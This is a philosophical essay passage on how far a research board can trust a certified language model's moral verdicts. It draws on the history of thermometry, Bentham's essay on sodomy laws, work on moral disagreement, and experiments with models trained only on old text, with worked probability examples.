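1. Its range overlaps with that of a trusted standard, and the two agree there.
2. Instruments with different sources of error agree with it in the new range.
3. A theory explains why it works, and therefore where it should stop working.

A language model can meet the overlap condition, since it can judge the settled cases as well as the contested ones. But Gmelin's thermometer also met it, and Wedgwood's clay did by way of the silver. *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, a review of Chang's book by a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, notes another danger, which is that two measures may track different properties that happen to go together in the range people have observed. In the board's settled cases, causing suffering and attracting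 condemnation go together in this way.

Language models with different sources of error are much harder to find. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that if several kinds of microscope, working on different physical principles, all show the same dots in a cell, it would be a preposterous coincidence if the dots weren't there. Language models from different companies are more like Regnault's mercury thermometers, which were made of different glass but all relied on mercury. Each company trains its models differently, but the models have all learned from much the same text. Comparing them can reveal a fault in one company's training, but it can miss an error they all share, just as ten mercury thermometers in Siberia would all have read far too low.

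Suppose five models answer a yes-or-no moral question, and each has an 80% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, all five are right about 33% of the time and all five are wrong about 0.03% of the time. A unanimous verdict is then correct with odds of about 1,000 to 1. Now suppose that on one question in ten, something in their shared training text leads all five to the same wrong answer, and that they are as good as before on the rest. The odds that a unanimous verdict is correct fall to

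(0.9 × 0.8⁵) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵) ≈ 3 to 1

The odds that a single model's verdict is correct would be about 2.6 to 1, so asking the other four adds very little. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and nobody seems to know the real one for contested moral questions. But models do share some faults. For example, Cheung and colleagues found that models from several companies had an exaggerated preference for doing nothing.

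Human judges would help somewhat, especially if they came from traditions that developed separately, although the model has probably read their books too. Chappell's aliens would be ideal because they formed their moral views without reading ours.

Once scientists understood that a mercury thermometer depends on the contraction of a liquid, they could see that it would fail when the mercury froze. Nobody has a theory of why a language model's moral verdicts should be right. What we know about training does predict a few failures, such as a bias towards human interests in a model trained only on human writing. But the board can't use that knowledge to work out where, between the broken promise and the macaques, the model's verdicts stop being reliable.

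Physicists began measuring temperature without a complete theory of heat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that, on Chang's view, they worked out what temperature was and how to measure it at the same time, using progress on each to refine the other. Moral philosophers could hope to do the same with rightness. But physicists also had to try each new thermometer on ice, steam and molten metal, which could surprise them because their behavior didn't depend on what anyone believed. Moral inquiry has no equally obvious source of surprises.

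### The escalating ladder

In an essay, Bentham's Bulldog proposes an escalating ladder in which philosophers assess AI systems, which then assess their successors. This is something like epistemic iteration. The plan relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce, so that assessors can judge systems somewhat better at philosophy than they are. For example, most philosophers can see that Derek Parfit's work is excellent, though few could have written it.

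The assessors grade reasoning, not conclusions, so a system that disagreed with them could still pass. This is an advantage over the board's answer key, but it also removes one way of noticing that something has gone wrong. The essay concedes that an ideal Kantian may be neither better nor worse at philosophy than an ideal utilitarian, in which case the ladder could lead to either. It also concedes that the ability to recognise better philosophy might run out at some level.

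Call a link sound if the assessors really do pick out the better philosophers in the next generation. If each link is sound with an independent probability of 0.95, five links are all sound with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

and ten with probability of about 0.60. To be 95% confident in all five, the developers would need each link to be sound with a probability of about 0.99. That is a lot to ask, because the plan uses every generation at the outer edge of what it can assess.

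The links probably aren't independent, since each generation learns from the last and from much the same text. This makes it more likely that all five are sound. If the links were always either all sound or all faulty, the probability would be 0.95. But any fault would then affect all five, so no later generation could be used to detect it.

As a safeguard, the essay proposes running several ladders and trusting the answers on which they converge. Systems that were finding the truth should converge, but the essay also predicts that AI systems will pick up many human intuitions from their training data, which would make them converge whether or not those intuitions were true. The developers would learn more from ladders that started from very different texts and different assessors.

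The ladder also needs outside checks, as Fahrenheit's vessel shows. His error shrank because the liquids supplied most of each reading. If each generation is judged only by the one before it, the ladder is like an experiment in which the vessel supplies everything, and a mistake in the first generation can last to the end. Developers could test each generation on problems with checkable answers, or have human philosophers go through a sample of its arguments line by line. If such checks caught and repaired half of the unsound links, each link would be sound with probability 0.975, and all five with probability about 0.88.

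These checks would work best on faults such as bad logic and false factual claims. Suppose instead the first assessors slightly preferred arguments that gave little weight to animals, and every later generation inherited that preference. The fifth generation might reason about the macaques better than any human, make no mistake a philosopher could find, and still give the animals too little weight.

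## What if some of the settled cases are wrong?

The research board could make the same kind of mistake as those first assessors, even about cases its members feel sure of. People in other centuries felt just as sure of things we now find appalling. If the board has made such a mistake, a judge who sees it will lose marks.

### What people used to agree on

The usual example is slavery, though it is hard to say who accepted it. The philosopher David Killoren has suggested that, throughout history, most of the people whose moral judgment we have reason to respect found slavery acceptable. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, doubts this. The opinions that have reached us come mainly from the powerful, who were also the most likely to benefit. Enslaved people often made up most of the population where slavery existed, and disapproval was fairly common where it didn't.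 An essay in *The Philosopher* mentions opponents in the ancient world too. So the agreement was mostly among free people in slave-owning societies.

The condemnation of sex between men in eighteenth-century Europe came closer to a real consensus. England hanged men for it, and Parliament did not decriminalise it until 1967, and then only in part. In about 1785 Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wrote that he had been tormenting himself for years to find a good reason why "all European nations" treated it so severely. His essay, which Louis Crompton edited as *Offences Against One's Self* (1978), is the earliest known argument for reforming the English law. Bentham never published it, and his notes show he was anxious about expressing such views.

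He knew that people had not always agreed about this. On his reading of the classics, nearly everyone in ancient Greece did it and nobody was ashamed of it, although men might be ashamed of excess or of taking the passive part. (Some of his examples involved boys, which most people today would condemn for other reasons.)

### Bentham takes the test

Bentham assumes that both partners are willing, since otherwise the act would be a kind of rape, which is a different crime. On that assumption it causes no pain, and it alarms nobody because only those who choose to take part are involved. The one remaining danger is that others will copy it, and that does no harm if the act itself does none.

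Bentham then addresses the reasons other writers had given. William Blackstone, the great authority on English law, classed the act as an offence against security, and Bentham complains that Blackstone never explains whose security. Montesquieu thought it weakened men. Bentham replies that the Greeks and Romans, who did it constantly, had a reputation for being stronger and braver than any modern nation. Voltaire thought it would destroy mankind if it became general. Bentham answers that population is limited by the food supply, not by the strength of men's desire for women, and that the argument counts much more strongly against celibacy. If concern for population justified burning these men alive, he writes, "monks ought to be roasted alive by a slow fire".

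Suppose that a board of English judges and bishops had put twenty settled questions to Bentham in 1785, and that he disagreed with them only on whether the law should hang men for having sex with each other. On the figures in the research board's original calculation, nineteen matches still favour a good judge by about 770 to 1, compared with 9,800 to 1 for a perfect score. One wrongly settled question therefore does little damage. With three, a judge who was right about everything would score seventeen, and the ratio would fall to about 5 to 1.

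But Bentham's examiners would hardly have treated his answer as just one error in twenty. The research board would reject a model that said the man may burn the cat, whatever else it got right, and the bishops would probably have reacted the same way to Bentham. An accepted answer that is wrong does the most harm when the evaluators feel most strongly about it.

The wording of the question would have mattered too. Bentham calls these acts "abominations" and the taste for them "perverted", though he may have said so to protect himself. He would have passed if the bishops had asked only whether the acts were disgusting. He disagreed with his contemporaries about whether disgust is a reason to punish anyone.

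### What false anchors do to the scores

Suppose a test has 100 settled cases and the accepted answers to five of them are wrong. An AI that judges every case correctly will disagree with the answer key on those five and score 95. An AI that always gives the evaluators' answers will score 100. A pass mark of 97 would accept the second AI and reject the first.

Lowering the pass mark to 95 would let the perfect judge pass, but also less accurate ones. If the questions are yes-or-no, a model that rejects five of the correct anchors and accepts all five false ones also scores 95, although it is wrong about ten cases. A judge that scores 95 could therefore have an accuracy anywhere from 90% to 100%.

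The board can be more precise if the judge's mistakes are independent of its own. Write q for the share of anchors that are correct, p for the judge's accuracy and a for the rate at which the judge agrees with the key. On a yes-or-no question, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Solving for the judge's accuracy gives

p = (a + q − 1) ÷ (2q − 1)

as long as more than half of the anchors are correct. Here is what the formula gives for a judge who agrees with the key 90% of the time:

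| Share of anchors that are correct | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 95% | 94% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 85% | 107%, which is impossible |

The judge appears more accurate as the key gets less accurate, because more of their disagreements come from the board's mistakes. The figure in the last row is impossible, so the assumption that the judge's mistakes are independent of the key's must be false there. If they were independent, the judge couldn't, in the long run, agree with the key more often than the key is right.

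Agreement well above q, the share of anchors that are correct, therefore suggests that the judge shares the board's errors. If five of the 100 anchors are wrong and a model agrees with 99, it must have accepted at least four of the wrong ones. A judge who made independent mistakes 5% of the time would accept that many of the five only about three times in 100,000.

Nobody knows q. The board can't count its false anchors, because it would remove any it recognised. It could estimate q from how sure its members are. If they are 99% sure of each of 100 anchors, they should expect one to be wrong. But nobody can check whether moral verdicts held with that confidence are right 99% of the time.

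We can't get a figure from history either. We could count how many of the settled opinions of 1785 we now reject, but we would be judging them by our own opinions, and the result would depend on which questions we chose. We would reject almost none of England's settled opinions about broken promises, for example, but many of those about sex, punishment and race.

The board could check for mistakes by asking a hospital in another country to answer the same 100 questions. If each question has one right answer and the hospitals disagree on ten, they have made at least ten mistakes between them, so at least one hospital got five or more wrong. The comparison would miss any mistakes they share. Mistakes can also come in groups, since one wrong idea about whose interests matter would lead to mistakes on every settled case that depends on it.

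### Is our own age any better?

Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that our society is probably doing something terrible without knowing it. He means serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many people are responsible.

His first argument is inductive. Nearly every other society has oppressed people for their race, sex or religion, fought needless wars or tortured prisoners, and many of those who took part seem to have sincerely believed they were doing right. The Romans prided themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and owned slaves. Williams's own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. If today's values are the right ones, his generation is the first to find them obvious. He thinks it naive to assume that ours is the first generation to get everything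 right. He expects whichever generation is first to have parents who were nearly right already.

His second argument counts the ways of going wrong. Suppose we are 95% confident in each of fifteen independent claims, such as that our prisons are not a moral catastrophe and that our neglect of the world's poor isn't one. The probability that all fifteen are true is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

so it is more likely than not that at least one is false. Williams considers this a cautious estimate. The real list is longer, and some of the possible mistakes exclude each other. We may be punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently, for instance, but for any one crime we can't be doing both. Fifteen independent risks of 5% give a 54% chance of at least one mistake, while fifteen that could never occur together would give 75%.

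The second argument threatens the board's answer key less than it may seem to. Most of Williams's examples, such as abortion, prisons, poverty and animals raised for food, are subjects people already argue about, so the board would count them as contested and leave them out. (One exception is the possibility that each human brain holds a second consciousness that spends its life obeying the first.) If the members are 99% sure of each of their twenty anchors, the chance that all of them are right is about 82%. The inductive argument is more worrying, because the people who kept slaves or hanged men for sodomy were often wrong about things they thought hardly worth discussing.

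### Reasons to trust the anchors anyway

The board can reply that many of its anchors have survived much scrutiny. People in very different societies have condemned breaking promises for convenience, and moral reformers have usually appealed to convictions like this instead of attacking them. Even the Romans, who watched people die in the arena for entertainment, thought it was wrong to kill for fun, though they made exceptions for slaves and condemned criminals. Past mistakes seem to have been more often about whom a rule protected than about the rule itself.

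But a conviction earns trust if people were free to attack it and the attacks failed, not just because it is old. Europeans had condemned sex between men for centuries when Bentham wrote in defence of it, but few people could safely argue that side, and even he kept his argument to himself. The board also can't assume that a serious error would have come to light by now. Christopher Brown, a historian of abolition who appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast, believes the way slavery became unacceptable suggests that moral progress is far from inevitable.

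Another reply is that past agreement often excluded the people it harmed. Slavery would never have been settled as acceptable if the evaluators had included enslaved people. The board can therefore ask the people an anchor affects before it calls the case settled. But macaques, pigs and people who haven't been born yet can't answer, so this precaution won't catch mistakes about them.

Some judgments that were later reversed also rested on factual errors, which a board can look for without settling any moral question. Sherman points out that defenders of American slavery relied on widespread falsehoods about race. Montesquieu and Voltaire also made factual claims, about strength and population. Killoren objects that many people still found slavery acceptable even though they had the same facts as its opponents and did not contradict themselves. Sherman answers that we now have important information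 about race that most of them lacked.

It is also hard to tell whether a false belief caused people to hold a moral view or only helped them justify it afterwards. A reviewer raised this problem with Sherman in the case of opponents of same-sex marriage. He largely agreed, but replied that an argument someone invents afterwards can still keep them from reconsidering their view.

### When one side is better placed

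McGrath holds that on hotly disputed moral questions we have no more reason to suspect our opponents of error than ourselves, because we lack an independent check. The philosopher Nathan King objected that the abolitionists did have such a reason, since many of their opponents had money invested in the slave trade. McGrath accepted this, but asked whether anyone could say the same about a present-day controversy.

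Sherman tried to, using same-sex marriage and the equality of women. He proposes that one side can claim to be better placed if it has an advantage that meets three conditions:

1. Most people who have a view on the matter agree that it is an advantage.
2. Opponents who lack it would probably have to admit that it is one if they thought about it.
3. There is a plausible explanation of why they haven't noticed that they lack it.

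Sherman has heard moving sermons in favour of equality at Unitarian services, but he can't count this as an advantage because his opponents would call it indoctrination. He can count a willingness to consider that you are wrong, because people without it will almost never correct their mistakes. Most of us readily notice this problem in people we disagree with. Sherman suspects that many opponents of equality think it would be wrong to doubt their faith, which would explain why they don't see the problem in their own case. He argues in the same way that it is an advantage to know how strongly people have resisted new moral ideas in the past, and to have some training in common errors of reasoning. His argument requires most people who have these advantages to support equality, even if most supporters of equality lack them.

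Sherman admits that he has no hard evidence for any of this, and that failing to notice faults in your own thinking is a poor reason to believe you have none. He treats his explanation as a hypothesis that still needs testing. He also notes that Bentham's basic arguments for accepting homosexuality, and Mary Wollstonecraft's for treating women as equals, have gradually won over most philosophers, though nobody in 1785 could have used that as evidence.

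The research board could use Sherman's conditions when it chooses its anchors. Its members gain nothing by condemning the man who burns the cat. But suppose they all eat pork and feel sure that a farmer may kill a healthy pig for meat. Nearly everyone agrees that having a stake in a question can distort a person's judgment, and Rawls excluded judgments on that ground. The board should leave the pig case off its answer key, however sure its members feel.

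### Models that have read only old books

The test of a model trained only on text from a slave-owning society can be adapted to any question on which opinion later changed. The AI researcher Owain Evans calls models trained only on old documents "vintage". In his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, he proposes testing whether they can forecast later events or reinvent later ideas. For example, a model that has read nothing after 1600 could be tested on whether it can reinvent Newton's laws. The talk doesn't propose a moral test.

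*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) built models to stand in for the people of each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, and measured the models' values with questionnaires. In one of its challenges, an AI system learns from each century's preferences in turn, and scores higher the closer its values come to those of later centuries. Some training methods followed the current century, while others projected the trend forward.

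Neither approach was clearly better. With one standard training technique, the best score was 29.5 for projecting and 23.3 for following. With another, it was 31.3 for projecting and 31.7 for following. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and concede that their models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. The models were also versions of Llama 3, a modern model, with extra training on old text, so even the one representing the seventeenth century had already been trained on a great deal of text about the twentieth.

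Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that this kind of extra training produces text that can fool an automated judge but not human readers. They tentatively concluded that researchers may have to train models on old prose from the start.

Several groups have since done so. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on English text from before 1931. They measured how surprising descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events, many from after 1930, were to the model, and tested whether it could learn to program from a few examples. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested theirs on 2,344 historical events. Keeping later text out is difficult, and talkie still picked up information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Its developers also used a modern model, Claude, to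 grade its answers in later training, which could have passed on some modern values.

So far, these models seem mostly to repeat the opinions of their period. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes small models trained on Polish text from before 1918. When the researchers gave two of them the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one continued with an antisemitic stereotype and the other with invented population figures. That phrase makes such text more likely, though, and the larger model continued a neutral opening with a birth notice.

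*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig et al., 2026) compared talkie with GPT-5.5 on twelve moral questions adapted from old opinion polls, such as whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband can support the household. The two models took opposite sides on ten. Talkie answered that interracial marriage was "unsuccessful" because racial differences were hostile to harmony. The researchers had chosen contested topics, so the result doesn't show how far the models differ about morality in general. Talkie agreed with the oldest available poll on only five of the eight questions they compared, although some of those polls were taken decades after its training text ends.

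Talking to such a model may do little to shake people's confidence in their own settled convictions. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and guess its moral verdicts. Those who talked to talkie came away with a lower opinion of the people of a century ago, but there was little sign that they reconsidered their own values any more than those who talked to GPT-5.5.

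Nobody seems to have tested whether a model trained only on old text can anticipate a later moral change. Bentham's case would be a good place to start. Training a model only on text from before 1785 would exclude his essay but could include Montesquieu, Voltaire and the Greek historians, all of whom he had read. Researchers could ask the model whether the argument about population also condemns monks, and then whether the punishment is still justified. They would have to include questions on which opinion has not changed, to catch a model that rejects whatever people believed at the time.

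A model that failed might not be capable enough, since far less text survives from before 1785 than Levine and colleagues had for talkie, and talkie is already much weaker than current models. A model that succeeded might be repeating dissenters from its training data. For example, a model trained on text up to 1800 that argued for the equality of women might have got the idea from Wollstonecraft. The researchers would also have to use their present moral convictions to decide which later changes were improvements.

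## May a certified judge overturn the convictions it was tested on?

Suppose the research board put the pig on its answer key after all. The members eat pork, and they all feel sure that a farmer may kill a healthy pig for meat. The model agreed with them on this and the other nineteen settled cases, so they certified it. A year later, while working through a question about the macaques, the model concludes that its answer about the pig was wrong and that the farmer may not kill the animal. It now rejects one of the convictions the board tested it on before certifying it.

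This is consistent because the board's trust rested on the whole record and depended very little on any one case. Originally, twenty matches favoured a good judge by about 9,800 to 1. If the members decide that the model is right about the pig and remove the case from the answer key, the other nineteen matches still favour a good judge by about 6,200 to 1. If they decide that it is wrong and count the case as a miss, the odds are about 770 to 1. People came to use the thermoscope to correct their sense of touch in much the same way.

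### Rawls's fourth test

Rawls allowed moral principles to correct people's judgments in this way. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, a principle that does well on his first three tests may still conflict with a few considered judgments. It passes the fourth if competent judges compare the two and come to feel that the judgments, rather than the principle, are mistaken.

In Rawls's example, sensible people often condemn someone for a trait he would have had whatever he chose, such as a timid temperament. This conflicts with the rule that nobody deserves moral condemnation for such traits. Rawls thought that people frequently withdraw the blame and accept the rule when someone points out the conflict.

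He also hoped to find out how the mistaken judgment arose, though he didn't insist on it. Ideally, the explanation would be an unnoticed false belief about the facts or a bias that people admit is narrow. That hope seems sensible, since a clever argument can also make people feel that a sound conviction is mistaken.

Under Rawls's test, people have to see the conflict and change their own minds. If the model gives only the verdict that killing the pig is wrong, the members have nothing to compare with their conviction. If it also gives an example they would object to, such as a farmer killing an equally intelligent dog for meat, they can consider whether they know of a relevant difference.

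### What one disagreement is worth

If the board has only the model's verdict, it can still treat the verdict as evidence:

odds that we are right, after the disagreement = odds before × (chance the judge disagrees if we are right ÷ chance it disagrees if we are wrong)

Suppose the members are 98% confident about the pig, which is odds of 49 to 1, and the model gets yes-or-no questions of this kind right 90% of the time, whether or not the board gets them right. If the model disagrees with the board, the odds fall to 49 × (0.1 ÷ 0.9), or about 5.4 to 1, and the members should remain about 84% confident. If the model is instead right 99% of the time, the odds fall to about 1 to 2, and they should be only 33% confident. When the errors are independent, the board should change its mind if the model's reliability on such questions exceeds the board's confidence.

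Twenty questions can't establish that much reliability. A judge who is right 99% of the time is only about seven times as likely to get all twenty right as one who is right 90% of the time.

The result also depends on whether the judge shares the board's errors, and on how sure the board is of its reliability:

| Judge | Disagrees if we are right | Disagrees if we are wrong | Our confidence afterwards |
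|---|---|---|---|
| 90% reliable, independent errors | 10% | 90% | 84% |
| 99% reliable, independent errors | 1% | 99% | 33% |
| As above, but shares half of our mistakes | 1% | 50% | 49% |
| Predicts our verdicts, with 1% slips | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Probably 99% reliable, but 5% likely to be guessing | 3.5% | 96.5% | 64% |

A judge who shares half of the board's mistakes will often fail to correct a real one, so its disagreement is weaker evidence that the board is wrong. The mirror in the fourth row disagrees only by accident, and its disagreement should change nothing. (Learning from the same texts as the board can also strengthen a correction, if it makes the judge very unlikely to depart from a conviction that is right. If the 1% in the third row were 0.1%, the members should be only about 9% confident afterwards.)

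In the last row, the board thinks the model is 99% reliable but allows a 5% chance that it only guesses on this kind of case. The disagreement raises that chance to 47%. A faulty judge is much more likely than a good one to contradict something that is probably true, so even a small doubt about the judge can justify keeping a firm conviction.

### The case for keeping the conviction

The philosopher G. E. Moore was famous for refusing to give up common sense because of a philosophical argument. Faced with an argument of Bertrand Russell's for scepticism, he replied that he was more certain that he was holding a pencil than that any of Russell's four assumptions was true. He could say this without first explaining what was wrong with Russell's argument. McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, gives the moral version:

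1. If nothing is wrong, then torturing innocent children just for fun isn't wrong.
2. Torturing innocent children just for fun is wrong.

Therefore, something is wrong.

A board can answer the model in this way even if it can't find a flaw in the model's reasoning. If an argument has five independent premises, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%. The board's members may well be more confident than that that burning the cat is wrong. Fuqua (2021), in *Ethical Mooreanism*, argues that some moral truths are as secure as Moore's examples in several important ways, and so are more credible than the premises of a sceptical argument taken together. *Metaethical Mooreanism* makes this reply to evolutionary arguments like Street's, which it says require many controversial commitments.

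McPherson is less hopeful about using Moore's reply in ethics. How confident we feel is some evidence of how good our grounds are, but people can also be confident because of wishful thinking. McPherson (2014), in *A Moorean defense of the omnivore?*, therefore suggests five things to check before putting a conviction ahead of an argument:

1. how confident we are of the conviction, compared with the claim that would replace it
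2. how widely people without philosophical training accept each of them
3. how many of our other beliefs we would have to give up
4. how well each fits with our best ways of finding things out, such as observation and science
5. how easily someone could explain the conviction away

The belief that I have hands does very well on all five. The belief that we may eat meat gets modest support from the first two, since many people hold it confidently. But we could give it up and still keep almost all our non-moral beliefs and many of our moral ones, and doing so wouldn't threaten observation or science. It is also easy to explain away, because people who eat meat every day, as their family and friends do, have a strong motive to think that eating meat is permissible. McPherson compares them to a member of a slave-owning family in the American South. The board's conviction about the pig therefore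 deserves less protection than its members' confidence suggests. Its conviction about the cat deserves more, since none of them has anything to gain from condemning the man.

A different defence of the board concerns the judge instead of the conviction. It comes from Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, although Elga begins by arguing that people should not favour an opinion merely because it is their own. Suppose you and a friend watch a long series of horse races, and you consider her as good as you are at seeing which horse won. If you were 70% confident of being right whenever you disagreed, you would end up almost certain that you were the better judge without being told any of the results, which is the same mistake Roxanne makes.

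Elga's rule is to ask how likely, before considering the disputed question, you would have thought you were to be right, given how the disagreement arose. If you work out your share of a modest dinner as $28 and your friend gets $280, you may favour your own answer, because you would have said in advance that an answer you found absurd was probably wrong.

Moral disagreements are harder to isolate from disagreements on related questions. Elga imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights play a large part in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable on the question as herself, so she need not give Beth's opinion equal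 weight.

One could object that Ann takes her own side on the linked questions for granted, and should treat the whole cluster as a single dispute. Elga replies that if Ann set aside everything she believes about the cluster, she would have no definite opinion about how reliable Beth is. But if they disagreed only about abortion and a few closely linked issues, Ann might have to give Beth's view considerable weight.

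By this standard, the board should take the model's correction about the pig seriously, because the model agrees with the board about almost everything else. The board could discount a model that also rejected its views on leather, mousetraps and guide dogs. However, the bishops could have dismissed Bentham the same way, by pointing to his other opinions about sex and punishment, and they would have found his answer absurd too. People have learned from experience that absurd answers about restaurant bills are usually wrong, but nobody has been able to check how often absurd moral answers are wrong.

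### The case for giving it up

Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, argues that we should expect some of our firmest moral reactions to be wrong. He discusses the trolley problem. Most people say that you may pull a lever to divert a trolley from five people towards one, but may not push a very large stranger off a footbridge into its path, even if that is the only way to save the five. Philosophers have spent decades looking for a principle that justifies the difference. One suggestion was that pushing the stranger uses him as a means. But most people would also pull a lever that sent the trolley round a loop where the stranger's body would stop it, which also uses him as a means.

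Joshua Greene, then at Princeton, looked for the cause of these judgments instead of a justification for them. He scanned people's brains while they considered such cases, and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the harm was close and personal. The few who approved of such harm to save more people took longer to answer. Singer explains that for most of human history, people could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting or pushing, so we evolved strong feelings about doing that but not about pulling levers. He thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing someone was possible a million years ago, and concludes that you should push the stranger.

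Singer keeps the judgment that five deaths are worse than one. He doesn't think evolution explains it, since natural selection gave us little concern for strangers as such, and he suggests that it may be a rational insight. He admits that Greene's results can't prove any moral view without further moral argument. The results discredit the reaction to pushing only if closeness makes no moral difference, which is part of what people disagree about. The evidence was also preliminary, and *Fresh Air?* notes that later research led to a slight revision of Greene's conclusion.

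Singer also relies on judgments about cases, as *Is it reasonable to rely on intuition in ethics* (2015) shows. His best-known argument for giving to famine relief starts from the conviction that you must save a child drowning in a shallow pond. *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* takes a middle position, giving intuitions a modest role without abandoning reflective equilibrium altogether. This seems closer to how a board should proceed. The board can lower its confidence in a conviction with a suspicious history without discarding its whole answer key.

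A board that did this might hope to settle the dispute by adjusting its principles and verdicts until they fit together again. In a 2010 paper, McGrath and another philosopher, Thomas Kelly, argued that this method, reflective equilibrium, isn't enough. They imagined someone who starts out confident that morality requires us to kill people at random now and then. He could bring all his principles and judgments into perfect agreement and still be completely unreasonable. One could require reasonable starting judgments, but then much of the important work is done before the adjusting begins.

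The board, too, could reach equilibrium by accepting the model's view of the pig and revising its principles about animals, or by rejecting that view and finding a principle that separates pigs from dogs. Coherence alone isn't enough to decide between these, so the board also has to ask what reason it had, besides its members' agreement, to believe that the farmer may kill the pig.

### How many convictions can go?

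On the board's original figures, the evidence still favours the judge by about 60 to 1 after two misses, but counts against it after four. A member who initially thought the judge was a hundred times more likely to be poor than good should stop trusting it at the second miss.

These figures treat every disagreement as separate. Suppose five of the twenty anchors are about what people may do to animals for food, clothing or convenience, and the model comes to reject the board's answer to all five. If they are five independent misses, the record favours a poor judge by about 33 to 1. But the model may have changed its mind about only one thing, which is how much an animal's interests count. If the board treats the five as one miss, the record favours a good judge by about 120 to 1. (To be consistent, it should also have counted them as one match when the model agreed.)

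A connected group of corrections is therefore hard to interpret. By Elga's reasoning, it makes the judge look less trustworthy about the whole subject, but a moral discovery would probably produce the same pattern. For example, people who stopped believing that race determined a person's worth had to change their minds about slavery, voting, marriage and schools. The board should look for the claim that connects the corrections and judge it directly, using the model's argument for it and any evidence of bias on either side.

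If the model rejects fourteen of the twenty anchors, including the burning cat and the broken promise, the board can no longer defer to it because of its record. Either the model is wrong about them and is a terrible judge, or it is right and the board's moral judgment was so poor that agreeing with the board was never good evidence that the model judges well. The board might still accept some of the model's arguments because it finds them convincing.

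The board could also gradually lose the settled cases it tests against. If it removes a case from the answer key whenever the model objects, the model will always have a perfect score on the cases that remain. Such a test is a no-lose investigation of the kind Titelbaum described. The board should therefore keep the original key and count every disagreement with it, including those the board has come to accept.

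Elga thinks we should usually give our past opinions plenty of weight if our outlook has changed only a little, and much less after a dramatic change. A board that accepted one correction a year might give the previous year's opinions plenty of weight every time, and still have nothing in common with the original board after fifteen years. So as a further check, the members could ask before each new correction whether the original board would have accepted the argument for it, as well as whether they accept it themselves.

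### Believing a correction and acting on it

The board doesn't have to be convinced about the pig before it changes the hospital's menu. McPherson thinks that the arguments for and against eating meat might leave us unable to know whether it is wrong. He is inclined to say that, other things being equal, we should then avoid what we have strong reason to think is wrong. (He acknowledges that philosophers disagree about this.)

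Suppose the members remain 84% confident that the farmer may kill the pig, as they should after a disagreement with a 90% reliable judge. Suppose also that serving pork, if it is wrong, is twenty times as bad as needlessly going without it. The expected loss from serving it is 0.16 × 20, or 3.2, compared with 0.84 × 1, or 0.84, from taking it off the menu. They should stop serving pork even though they still think it is probably permissible.

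Caution can also be a reason for the board not to act on a correction it believes. Suppose the members are 98% confident that doctors must ask competent patients before entering them in a risky trial, and a 99% reliable model rejects that conviction. Their confidence should fall to 33%. The philosopher Stephen Napier argues that people should not act on doubtful beliefs when they are considering harming or killing human beings. Suppose also that enrolling patients without consent, if wrong, is twenty times as bad as asking them unnecessarily. If asking unnecessarily counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 6.6 for enrolling them without asking and 0.67 for asking. The doctors should keep asking, even though the board now thinks they probably don't have to.

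Both examples have an easy and safe option, which is to leave out the pork or to ask the patient, but the macaque experiment has none. If the board forbids it and the model was wrong, several thousand people may die for lack of a vaccine. If the board permits it and the model was right, forty animals will suffer and die in an experiment that should not have happened. Postponing the decision isn't safe either, because people will keep catching the disease while the board waits.
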